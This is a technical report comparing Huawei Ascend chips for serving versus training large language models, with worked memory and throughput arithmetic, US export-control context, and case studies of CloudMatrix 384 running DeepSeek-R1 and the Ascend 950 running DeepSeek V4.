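# Chinese AI chips for running copied frontier models, compared with training new ones

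## What a chip needs to run a model and what it needs to train one

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a modern AI model's work. Nvidia, an American company, designs the accelerators that most of the world's AI developers use. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group whose accelerators are called Ascend. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the newest Ascends' logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data.

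Huawei's chips are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's, and the gap is wider for training new frontier models than for running finished ones. A government or company might obtain a frontier model that somebody else trained, by stealing it or by using its outputs to build a close imitation. Whether its chips' weakness in training would still matter depends first on what running a model requires of a chip and how far that differs from what training requires.

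A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Its input and output text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and serving is inference for many users or software agents at once.

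A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model handles a request in two stages that strain different parts of the chip. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input in parallel. It fetches each block of weights from memory once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic units limits how fast it can work. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. It fetches the weights again for every token and, for a single user, uses each of them once per fetch, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting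 for data. The limit in this stage is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units each second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of designs from GPUs to experimental photonic chips, concludes that memory, not arithmetic, is the decisive constraint on the hardware.

During prefill the chip also stores intermediate results for each input token, the "keys" and "values" through which the model relates later tokens to earlier ones. This store is the KV cache. It spares the chip from reprocessing the whole text for each new token, but the chip has to reread all of it at every decode step, and it grows by one entry with every token. Its size in bytes is

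2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × bytes per number

where the heads are parallel parts of each layer's attention mechanism and the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits per number, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB for an input of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. Every user needs a separate cache. Ten people working with long documents would therefore fill about 430 GB, three times the size of the weights. Designers have found ways to shrink it: the attention mechanism in DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models stores a compressed version roughly a tenth the size that the original method would need. The holder of a copied model inherits whatever cache design its developer chose.

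### One model on one chip

A dense model of 100 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, has 100 GB of weights. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of its 2026 flagship chip with the faster memory, moves 4 TB of data a second and is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The chip can read all the weights about 40 times a second, and each reading yields one token, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), or 200 billion in total. Generating 40 tokens a second therefore uses 8 trillion operations a second, or 0.8% of the chip's rating.

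Huawei's 950PR, offered for prefill, pairs the same compute die with cheaper memory that moves only 1.6 TB a second. Our single user would get 16 tokens a second on it, but prefill would hardly slow down. An input of 10,000 tokens requires 2,000 trillion operations, or two seconds of work at full rating on either version, while fetching the weights once takes 25 milliseconds on the 950DT and 63 on the 950PR. An operator short of HBM can therefore use the 950PR for prefill and keep its faster memory for decode. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for a personal AI computer, describes separate machines for prefill and decode as common in data centers.

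### Batching

Serving one person at a time leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic idle. Operators recover much of it by batching: the server collects requests from many users and advances all of them by one token in each pass. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the shared fetch of the weights to "one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders". Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for one step, in the simplest case of a dense model on one chip with short inputs, as

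the larger of p × N ÷ B and 2 × N × b ÷ C

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the arithmetic speed. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, and the right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic. They are equal when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), which for the example chip is 125. With 125 users, each still gets 40 tokens a second, and the chip turns out 5,000 a second in all. Beyond that point everyone slows down and total output stays where it is, so Erdil recommends sending further requests to another copy of the model.

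The KV caches reduce the figure sharply, because the chip reads the weights once for a whole batch but must also read a separate cache for each user. The 950DT has up to 144 GB of memory, which leaves 44 GB for caches after the weights are loaded. If the model's caches were the size of Llama 3 70B's, that would be enough for 32 users with about 4,000 tokens each, or for one user with 128,000. In either case the chip would read about 143 GB per step and complete 28 steps a second. The 32 users would get about 900 tokens a second in total, with the arithmetic units running at a little under a fifth of their rated speed, while the single user would get 28 tokens a second. Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 are a 96 GB version of the chip, which could not hold the weights.

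*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses a similar calculation to show how strongly cache size affects output. Its example runs an older Llama model with 13 billion parameters on eight of Google's accelerators. Memory runs out beyond 16 users, when the chips produce about 790 tokens a second. With a cache one fifth the size, the same chips can serve 64 users and produce about 3,760 tokens a second. All these figures are ceilings, because they assume that the chip overlaps its work perfectly. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), which measured real GPUs, likewise found that memory bandwidth limited even large batches and left most of the arithmetic capacity unused.

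Spreading one copy of the model over several chips makes room for more caches. Eight 950DTs have 1,152 GB in total. The weights take 100 GB, and the rest could hold caches for about 780 users at 4,000 tokens each. The formula in How To Scale Your Model adds the time for reading caches to the larger of Erdil's two terms. It gives about 1,900 tokens a second for each chip, twice the rate of a chip running alone, though each user would get about 19 a second instead of 28. This estimate leaves out network delay, which matters because the chips have to combine partial results in every layer. Erdil shows that this delay grows with the number of chips, so that past a certain number, adding more makes each token slower.

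Mixture-of-experts models need linked chips even more. They save arithmetic, since each token takes 2 operations per active parameter, but every expert still has to stay loaded in memory. In a large batch, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips read most of the weights at each step while each expert handles only a fraction of the batch. Keeping the arithmetic units busy then takes an even larger batch, which needs more cache. This is why a chipmaker with weak individual chips may focus on joining hundreds of them with a fast network.

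### What training adds

Training uses the same forward pass as inference, then adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The usual estimate for training is therefore 6 operations per active parameter per token, compared with 2 for inference.

The number of tokens matters more than the factor of three. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Patel and Singh list for Llama 3, would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The example chip would need 285 years at full rating, even though the model is small by frontier standards. Training doesn't face a bottleneck like the 40-tokens-a-second one because, like prefill, it applies each block of weights to many tokens at once, so what matters is how much arithmetic the chip can do.

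Training also takes far more memory per parameter. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, How To Scale Your Model puts the weights at 26 GB during inference. During training, the weights and the running statistics that guide their updates take about 140 GB, and the intermediate results saved for the backward pass take about 2.5 TB more.

Frontier training runs spread this work over tens of thousands of chips. Each group of chips processes a different slice of the data with identical weights. At the end of every step, the groups pool their proposed changes and apply the same update before continuing, so every group has to wait for the slowest. Epoch AI notes that the communication overhead grows at this scale and leaves arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. A chip's rating is then a weaker guide to its useful output than the network and software around it. Huawei's programming software,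 CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

Chip failures are another problem in training. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a training run on 20,000 chips would lose one about every two hours. Each failure stops the whole run until the operator swaps in a spare and restarts from the last saved state, unless the system has been built to carry on without the failed chip.

Inference at scale doesn't require all the chips to work in step, as training does. The simplest way to serve more people, according to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), is replication, in which the operator installs identical copies of the model and each handles its own requests. A copy of a large model may need dozens of linked chips that depend on one another, but the copies need no connection between them. They can sit in different cities and run on different makes of chip, and an operator can add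 them as deliveries arrive. When a chip fails, one copy drops out and its users are moved to others. Unlike training, inference must be fast for each individual user. Two tokens a second is too slow for someone waiting at a screen, however many other people the same chip is serving, though agents that work overnight can tolerate slower speeds.

Running and training a model overlap in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the chips generate long answers, which is mostly decode, and then update the weights, which is training. Light fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, about a day for 70 of the example chips at full rating and perhaps several days in practice. Someone with a copied model could therefore adapt it on hardware that falls far short of what training its successor would require.

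According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the lowest precision both chips support, nearly seven times the Ascend 950DT's 2 × 10¹⁵. The B300's memory bandwidth is 8 TB a second and the 950DT's is 4. One Nvidia chip is therefore worth about two of Huawei's when decode is the bottleneck, and nearly seven when arithmetic is. This is the main technical reason to expect Chinese hardware to do better at serving than at training. But serving also includes prefill, where the larger gap applies, and an agent that reads a large body of code to write a few lines spends much of its computing on prefill. Epoch AI also expects the real difference to be larger than the specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips.

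### What US controls cover

The US government restricts China's access to finished AI chips, to HBM and to the equipment for making both. Its first broad rule on AI chips, in October 2022, set thresholds for processing power and for the speed of links between chips, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Training depends heavily on both. Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China until a revision in October 2023 restricted those too. Licensing terms later covered memory bandwidth as well. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge exports to China case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 with memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB a second, and presume denial for anything stronger. That ceiling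 is well above the 4 TB a second of Huawei's 950DT. The controls on HBM date from December 2024, when the Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) described it as "critical to both AI training and inference at scale" and announced controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. American suppliers also need a license to sell controlled goods to Huawei, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted firms. CXMT was not on that list in September 2025 and could still buy American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

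A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the license requirement to chips for data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

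## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 serving DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

In 2025 Huawei published the first detailed account of a very large model running on Ascend chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) explains how Huawei's engineers served DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek had developed R1 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links for the Chinese market, and released the model's weights that January. Huawei's engineers therefore faced much the same task as anyone who obtains a finished model and wants to run it on Chinese hardware. But they had advantages that a thief might lack. DeepSeek had published R1's architecture and described its own serving system, and R1's compressed KV cache makes it easier to serve than most models of its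 size.

Employees of Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models, wrote the paper and ran its tests on Huawei's own cloud. Outsiders could download R1 and repeat the accuracy tests on other hardware, and analysts could take the chips apart, but to check the throughput figures they would have needed a supernode and the two companies' tuned software.

### The chip and the supernode

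The Ascend 910C was Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025. Its package holds two identical logic dies and eight memory stacks, which store a total of 128 GB and deliver 3.2 TB a second. It is rated at 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,504 trillion with 8-bit integers (INT8), the format the engineers converted R1 to. Nvidia's H800 has almost the same memory bandwidth, 3.35 TB a second, but is about a third faster at arithmetic. By these specifications, the 910C should come close to the H800 in decode and fall further behind in prefill.

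At 8 bits per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB. Six 910Cs have just enough memory to hold them, but good throughput takes far more chips. Huawei therefore built a supernode, a group of accelerators with a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 general-purpose processors. Its 48 servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks hold network switches. Each chip can send nearly 400 GB a second over the network. Bandwidth between servers is within 3% of the bandwidth inside one, and a small message takes 1.9 microseconds between servers, compared with 1.2 inside one. Between supernodes, the limit drops to 50 GB a second per chip.

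Nvidia's comparable product, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the performance of one 910C at a third of a Blackwell's. With more than five times as many chips, the supernode has almost twice the arithmetic speed of the Nvidia rack, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. Huawei's individual chips can't match Nvidia's because export controls prevent it from using the densest manufacturing processes, but it can connect many chips in large networks, and China has the electricity to run them.

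Huawei's links are optical because the racks are too far apart for the copper cables that Nvidia uses. In 2022 Nvidia announced a system of 256 H100s with optical links, but according to Patel and colleagues it never put the machine into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

### From prompt to answer

The tests used 256 of the 384 chips. Huawei's software divides the hardware into separate pools for prefill, decode and caching, and an operator can resize each pool as the mix of requests changes.

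A new request goes to one of six prefill groups of 16 chips each. The group first checks the caching pool, which is ordinary memory attached to the servers' general-purpose processors, for KV cache covering the opening of the prompt. Some may be there if the user is continuing a conversation or if many prompts start with the same instructions. The chips fetch whatever they find, process the rest of the prompt and save the new KV cache for later. They then send the complete cache to the decode pool, a single group of 160 chips that generates the answer. Every chip can reach the whole caching pool at about the same speed, so the scheduler can give a request to any free group instead of waiting for the one that handled the user's last message.

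The savings depend on how much text repeats. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, prefill throughput rose 2.28-fold when the pool held 90% of each prompt, and the wait for the first token fell by 59%. When it held 50%, the wait fell by about a third, from roughly 2.5 seconds to 1.7. DeepSeek has reported cache hit rates above 56%, so the 50% case is realistic.

The decode pool uses expert parallelism, placing different experts on different chips. In most of R1's layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The pool's 160 chips contain 320 logic dies, and each die holds one expert per layer. The 256 distinct experts occupy 256 dies, copies of the shared expert occupy 32, and duplicates that relieve the busiest experts occupy the other 32. DeepSeek's own H800 system put three experts on each GPU. A die with only one reads fewer weights at each step and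 can apply them to a very large batch. In the main test the pool served 15,360 users at once, so the average expert received tokens from 480 of them at every step.

This arrangement creates a lot of network traffic, because in each of these layers every token's data has to travel to the dies that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. The usual method takes three rounds of messages among all the dies, first to share which tokens are going where, then to deliver them, and then to return the results. Zuo and colleagues replaced these with two "fused" operations that combine the sending with the calculations around it. Each die converts a token's data to 8-bit values before sending it, which cuts the message from 14 KB to 7.5 KB. It writes the message directly into memory that the receiving die has reserved in advance, and it prepares the next token while the last one is on its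 way. With 256 dies, delivery took 152 microseconds and the return trip took 149. DeepSeek's software for the H800, which used the slower network between Nvidia servers, took 194 microseconds for delivery and 360 for the return trip.

Communication still takes up much of each step. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025), which describes a second serving system for the same hardware, reports that the two exchanges took about 36% of decode time. To hide some of the delay, Zuo and colleagues split each batch in two, so the chips can work on attention for one half while the other half goes through the experts. They also use a small module, supplied with R1, that predicts one token ahead. The main model checks the prediction in its next pass, and each correct prediction saves a pass.

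### Throughput compared with Nvidia systems

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with published figures for R1 and a closely related model on Nvidia chips, and did not run the systems side by side. SGLang, listed in the table, is an open-source program for serving models.

| System | Prefill, tokens a second per chip | Decode, tokens a second per chip | Time per output token in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
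| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms |
| SGLang on Nvidia H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | about 55.6 ms |
| DeepSeek on Nvidia H800, blog post | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
| DeepSeek on Nvidia H800, profiling data | 7,839 | 2,325 | about 50.2 ms |

The 910C achieved about 90% of the H100's throughput in both stages, which is a strong result for prefill given the chip's lower arithmetic speed. The higher prefill figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens a second, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across the experts. DeepSeek's profiling run may have had a nearly even load, which would explain part of its lead.

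Zuo and colleagues also divide each system's throughput by its rated arithmetic speed. By this measure, their system is the most efficient of the four in decode, with 1.29 tokens a second per trillion operations a second, against 1.10 for SGLang. The measure favors the 910C, because decode depends more on memory bandwidth, which is nearly equal in the 910C and the H100. Per terabyte a second of bandwidth, the 910C produced about 610 tokens a second and the H100 about 650. The results are good evidence that Huawei's engineers matched what others had got out of Nvidia's chip, but don't show that they exceeded it.

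The tests measured prefill and decode separately, but the results can be combined to estimate the chip time for a whole request. A request with 4,096 input tokens and 256 output tokens, the lengths in the main decode test, needs about 0.72 seconds of one chip's time for prefill and 0.13 for decode. Without caching, prefill would take up 85% of the hardware's time. Decode would take up most of it for short questions with long chains of reasoning. For agents that mostly read, the 910C's weaker arithmetic matters more than its decode throughput suggests.

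The decode figures also depend on how often the guessed tokens are right. Zuo and colleagues assumed 70%, as SGLang's developers did. At the main test's batch size, guessing made each layer about 44% slower, so it raises throughput only if more than about 44% of the guesses are right. In the xDeepServe team's test, 90% of the guesses were right, and throughput reached 2,400 tokens a second per chip at 50 ms per token, with prompts and answers of about 2,000 tokens each. At 70%, the same run would have produced about 2,150 tokens a second per chip. The two Huawei papers therefore agree fairly well, although neither is an independent check on the other.

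### The price of faster answers

At 50 ms per token, each user receives 20 tokens a second. To go faster, the operator has to put fewer users on each chip:

| Users per chip | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
| 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 8 | 67 | 538 |

Making answers a little over three times as fast cuts each chip's output to 28% of its previous level, so the same total output would take 3.6 times as many chips. Output falls because the chips lose much of the benefit of batching, and because the fixed delays in the network and software don't shrink with the number of users. An operator short of chips would therefore have to serve far fewer users to give them faster answers.

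Longer texts also reduce throughput because they need larger caches. With 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, each chip could serve 128 users and produced 2,733 tokens a second. The xDeepServe paper gives an example with longer inputs, averaging 13,000 tokens, from what it calls a representative production workload. The system used 128 chips, half for prefill and half for decode. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then received about 29 a second. The paper doesn't give the throughput, so the example shows that the system can be responsive with long inputs but not how many chips that takes per user.

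### Accuracy

To check whether converting R1 to INT8 had damaged it, Zuo and colleagues compared their version with DeepSeek's official online service on 16 benchmarks in English, Chinese, mathematics and coding. Their version scored lower on 11 and higher on five. The largest drop was 0.73 percentage points, on a Chinese factual quiz. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two scores were 71.66% and 71.77%. They ran the two mathematics competitions 32 times each to reduce the effect of chance. The results are good evidence that R1 kept its abilities on short, self-contained problems, but none of the benchmarks tests the long sequences of actions that agents carry out, in which small errors could accumulate.

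### Results with other software and fewer engineers

Much of this performance comes from software, and results vary widely between serving programs. *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) found that xLLM, one of several such programs for Ascend chips, ran R1 on 16 of the older Ascend 910B chips with about 12 times the throughput of vLLM-Ascend, a version of a popular open-source program, and 1.7 times that of Huawei's own MindIE. On eight 910Cs, xLLM had about 1.4 times MindIE's throughput.

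Ordinary users can have much more trouble running models on Ascend chips than Huawei does. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had to make 12 changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend and turn off several features that would have made it faster. The chips faulted intermittently under sustained load, so a separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell when more arrived. Both versions eventually ran correctly, and Yu considers the hardware capable.

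Yu's measurements were coarse, and one of the versions had an added image-reading component that put unusual demands on the software. Those demands also make the study relevant to a copied model, because many of the failures arose when the model combined features that the Ascend software's developers had not tested together. A stolen American model with an unpublished architecture would probably cause similar failures. Its holder might approach the throughput in Zuo and colleagues' tests with the help of a team like Huawei's, but a small group working alone should expect results closer to Yu's.

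### Power, optics and foreign parts

Patel and colleagues estimate that the supernode draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computing speed. SemiAnalysis estimates the total at close to 500 kW, according to the technology site BestHub. That comes to 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the processors, switches and optics. At that power, each output token takes about 0.67 joules at 1,943 tokens a second per chip, and about 2.4 joules at the fastest setting tested.

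The H100 is no more energy-efficient. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, which comes to 0.69 joules per token at SGLang's throughput. The supernode is inefficient only compared with Blackwell. A million output tokens take a little under 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents in most countries. Patel and colleagues argue that power does not limit AI in China, which since about 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid contains.

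The optical links require 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Each is another part that can fail. Since decode spreads one copy of the model over many dies, a single failure can leave all the others idle. The xDeepServe team at first restarted an entire cluster whenever a chip failed. Its later software drops the failed part and continues on fewer dies, using the duplicate experts to replace those lost. It can also work around faults in a chip's memory, which the team describes as common.

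A more serious drawback is the number of chips the system needs, because China is short of them. The supernode contains 768 logic dies, compared with 144 in the Nvidia rack. Per unit of arithmetic speed, Huawei uses roughly three times as many dies as Nvidia to make up for its weaker chips.

China did not make most of these dies either. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and older-generation memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues write that Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. By their count, TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Samsung told the hardware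 news site Wccftech that it strictly follows US export rules. Huawei had stockpiled a large amount of Korean memory before the December 2024 controls.

Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The throughput Huawei reported in 2025 therefore came from a chip it could not have made in the same numbers from Chinese parts. Each logic die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimeters. Huawei cut that to about 400 for its successor, the Ascend 950, probably because SMIC has more trouble than TSMC making large dies without defects.

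## Huawei's Ascend 950 serving DeepSeek V4 in 2026

Huawei's 2025 figures came from tests on its own cloud. By December 2026, DeepSeek was serving paying customers on Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, and had published its serving code and some operating figures. This is the strongest evidence yet that Chinese chips can serve a large modern model in production.

DeepSeek's V4 family has a large model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. DeepSeek released a preview of both in April 2026 and later updated Flash to V4.1. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), reports that DeepSeek designed the family partly for inference on Ascend chips. DeepSeek's results therefore show what the chips can do with a model that suits them, whereas a stolen American model would have been designed for other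 hardware.

### Two chips from one design

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same pair of compute dies but different memory.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | prefill and recommendation systems | decode and training |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | up to 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB a second | 4 TB a second |
| Huawei's name for the memory | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |

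The 950DT's links to other chips carry 2 TB a second, and Huawei's design for the new generation joins up to 8,192 chips in one supernode, according to Peddie in *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor*. The 950PR came out first, in early 2026. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter but later planned to deploy it on its cloud in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

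Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. TrendForce, relaying Chinese press reports, calls it HBM. It gives lower figures of 112 GB and 1.4 TB a second for the chip as sold in Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which draws 600 watts. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind found in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. The 950PR also has only half the bandwidth of the older 910C for the same capacity, and CXMT was making very little HBM when production began. Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed something in between. Huawei's monitoring tool labels the memory "HBM", but the label could be left over from earlier chips. If the 950PR doesn't use HBM, Huawei can build more chips in total, because its scarce HBM can go to the 950DT.

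### Kernels, CUDA and CANN

A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Running a model launches a long series of kernels. The mathematics is the same on every chip, but a fast kernel has to cut the matrices into tiles that fit the chip's small internal memories, share the tiles among the cores and fetch the next ones before the cores run out of work. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU won't run on an Ascend, and a literal translation is likely to be slow because those choices depend on the hardware.

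CUDA is Nvidia's toolkit of compilers, ready-made kernels and communication software, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. CUDA has been around since 2007, and most AI developers write for it first. Huawei began to open CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract more developers.

The toolkits also differ because the chips are designed differently. An Ascend has "cube" cores for matrix arithmetic and "vector" cores for most other calculations, and each kind can run its own code. Nvidia puts both kinds of unit inside each core, so an Ascend programmer has to coordinate two sets of cores where a CUDA programmer handles one. The 950 also has small general-purpose processors for irregular work such as scheduling, and a separate engine that exchanges data with other chips while the cores keep calculating.

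New models make this work harder because they often contain operations that nobody has written a kernel for. V4 has two new kinds of attention. One merges the KV cache entries of every four tokens, then picks out the merged entries that matter for the next token. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens. Shan and colleagues report that together they shrink the cache 50-fold for a million-token input.

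AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, had trouble with these operations when V4 came out. On the first day, its MI355X chip generated only one or two tokens a second per user, because much of the model ran on slow general-purpose code. AMD's engineers wrote optimized kernels and raised throughput more than 100-fold within 26 days. Nvidia's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, produced corrupted output for more than a week without crashing, because one kernel was written for internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro's have 7,168. A new model design can therefore cause trouble on any company's chips, not only Huawei's.

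Huawei did better than AMD. Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA were the only toolkits that could run V4 well on its first day, and only CUDA could do so for DeepSeek's previous generation. Huawei published an optimization guide, benchmark figures and a trace of the model running on the 950DT. The trace shows fused kernels like those in the CloudMatrix system, and the shared expert runs at the same time as the others. Huawei also reported the time for a whole decode step, so users could calculate generation speed from the number of guessed tokens accepted on their own texts. Its R1 results had assumed that 70% of guessed tokens would be accepted.

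### From the V4 preview to DeepInfer

At first DeepSeek lacked the chips to take full advantage of this. Part of its public service ran on Huawei hardware from the day V4 was released, but DeepSeek warned that throughput would be limited until 950PR supernodes "ship at scale" in the second half of the year, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

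On September 30 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six programming tools, five of them its own. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, FlashMLA handles attention, and DeepEP moves tokens between chips that hold different experts. TileKernels and DeepSelect are also kernel libraries. The sixth tool, TileLang, is a higher-level language for writing kernels that lets a compiler work out more of the details for each chip. It comes from a separate open-source project. All six already had versions for Nvidia chips.

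DeepSeek writes software for Huawei's chips as part of a trade, according to Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). DeepSeek can't buy the Nvidia chips it needs, and Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to prove that its chips work. DeepSeek also knows which operations its models use most and what its traffic looks like, while a chipmaker writing general-purpose kernels would have to guess at both. Such close cooperation is unusual. An engineer told 凤凰网科技 in *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), a Chinese news feature, that it adds greatly to the workload, and model companies tend to choose chips whose software is already mature.

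Shan and Patel also tested a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 56 vector cores. In one test, they ran copies of a small program in which each memory read gave the address of the next, so the chip could not fetch ahead. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies running and 182 with 56. With 64 copies it took 391, apparently because eight of them had to wait for a free core. A kernel that splits its work into 64 equal pieces would take about twice as long on this chip as one that uses 56. Many dies fall short of the full design, so Huawei sells 950s with different numbers of working cores, and code tuned for one may waste part of another.

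They conclude that Huawei's software is already mature and that DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI calls CANN far less mature than CUDA. Both judgments can be right, since most developers don't have DeepSeek's engineers. Yu had to patch the serving software in a dozen places when working with V4-Flash on older Ascends. The gap may be narrowing for ordinary customers too. According to Wccftech, people with knowledge of technology firms' plans told Reuters that the firms were happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA.

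On October 20, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program that runs its large-scale services (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On December 1, it added the production code for the Ascend 950. The license lets anyone use and modify the code. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that the public version supports one model, V4.1-Flash, and provides offline inference, which processes a prepared set of requests. Anyone who wanted to serve live users would have to add that capability.

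Someone with a stolen model could reuse much of this software, because matrix multiplication and the exchange of tokens between experts are similar in most large mixture-of-experts models. The attention kernels would help only if the model's attention resembled DeepSeek's, and the holder would need engineers to write any kernels that were missing.

### Two hours of production traffic

With the code, DeepSeek published figures from two hours of live service on 950DT machines running V4.1 Flash. Inputs averaged 98,440 tokens, which is typical for agents that carry a long history of documents and earlier actions. Half of requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and 90% within 459 milliseconds. Each user then received about 138 tokens a second. Huawei's R1 system in 2025 gave each user 20 tokens a second at its main setting, but R1 was a different model with a much less compact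 cache.

DeepSeek's system already had 97.2% of the input in its cache, so it had to process only about 2,760 new tokens per request on average, and no chip read all 98,000 tokens in a quarter of a second. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the prefill throughput at full load as 26,030 tokens a second per chip excluding cached tokens and 929,600 including them. The second figure is the first divided by 2.8%, the share of the input that was new. With nothing in the cache, each request would have taken nearly four seconds of one chip's time instead of about a tenth of a second.

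This favors agents, which resend their growing history to the model at every step. It would help much less with a stream of unrelated documents, such as intercepted messages.

V4's compact cache also helps, because the system has to store old entries and fetch them quickly. If the cache were as large per token as Llama 3 70B's, an input of 98,440 tokens would take up about 32 GB, and loading it within 277 milliseconds would require more than 115 GB a second for that one request. A copied model with a larger cache would respond more slowly or need more hardware to store and move the data.

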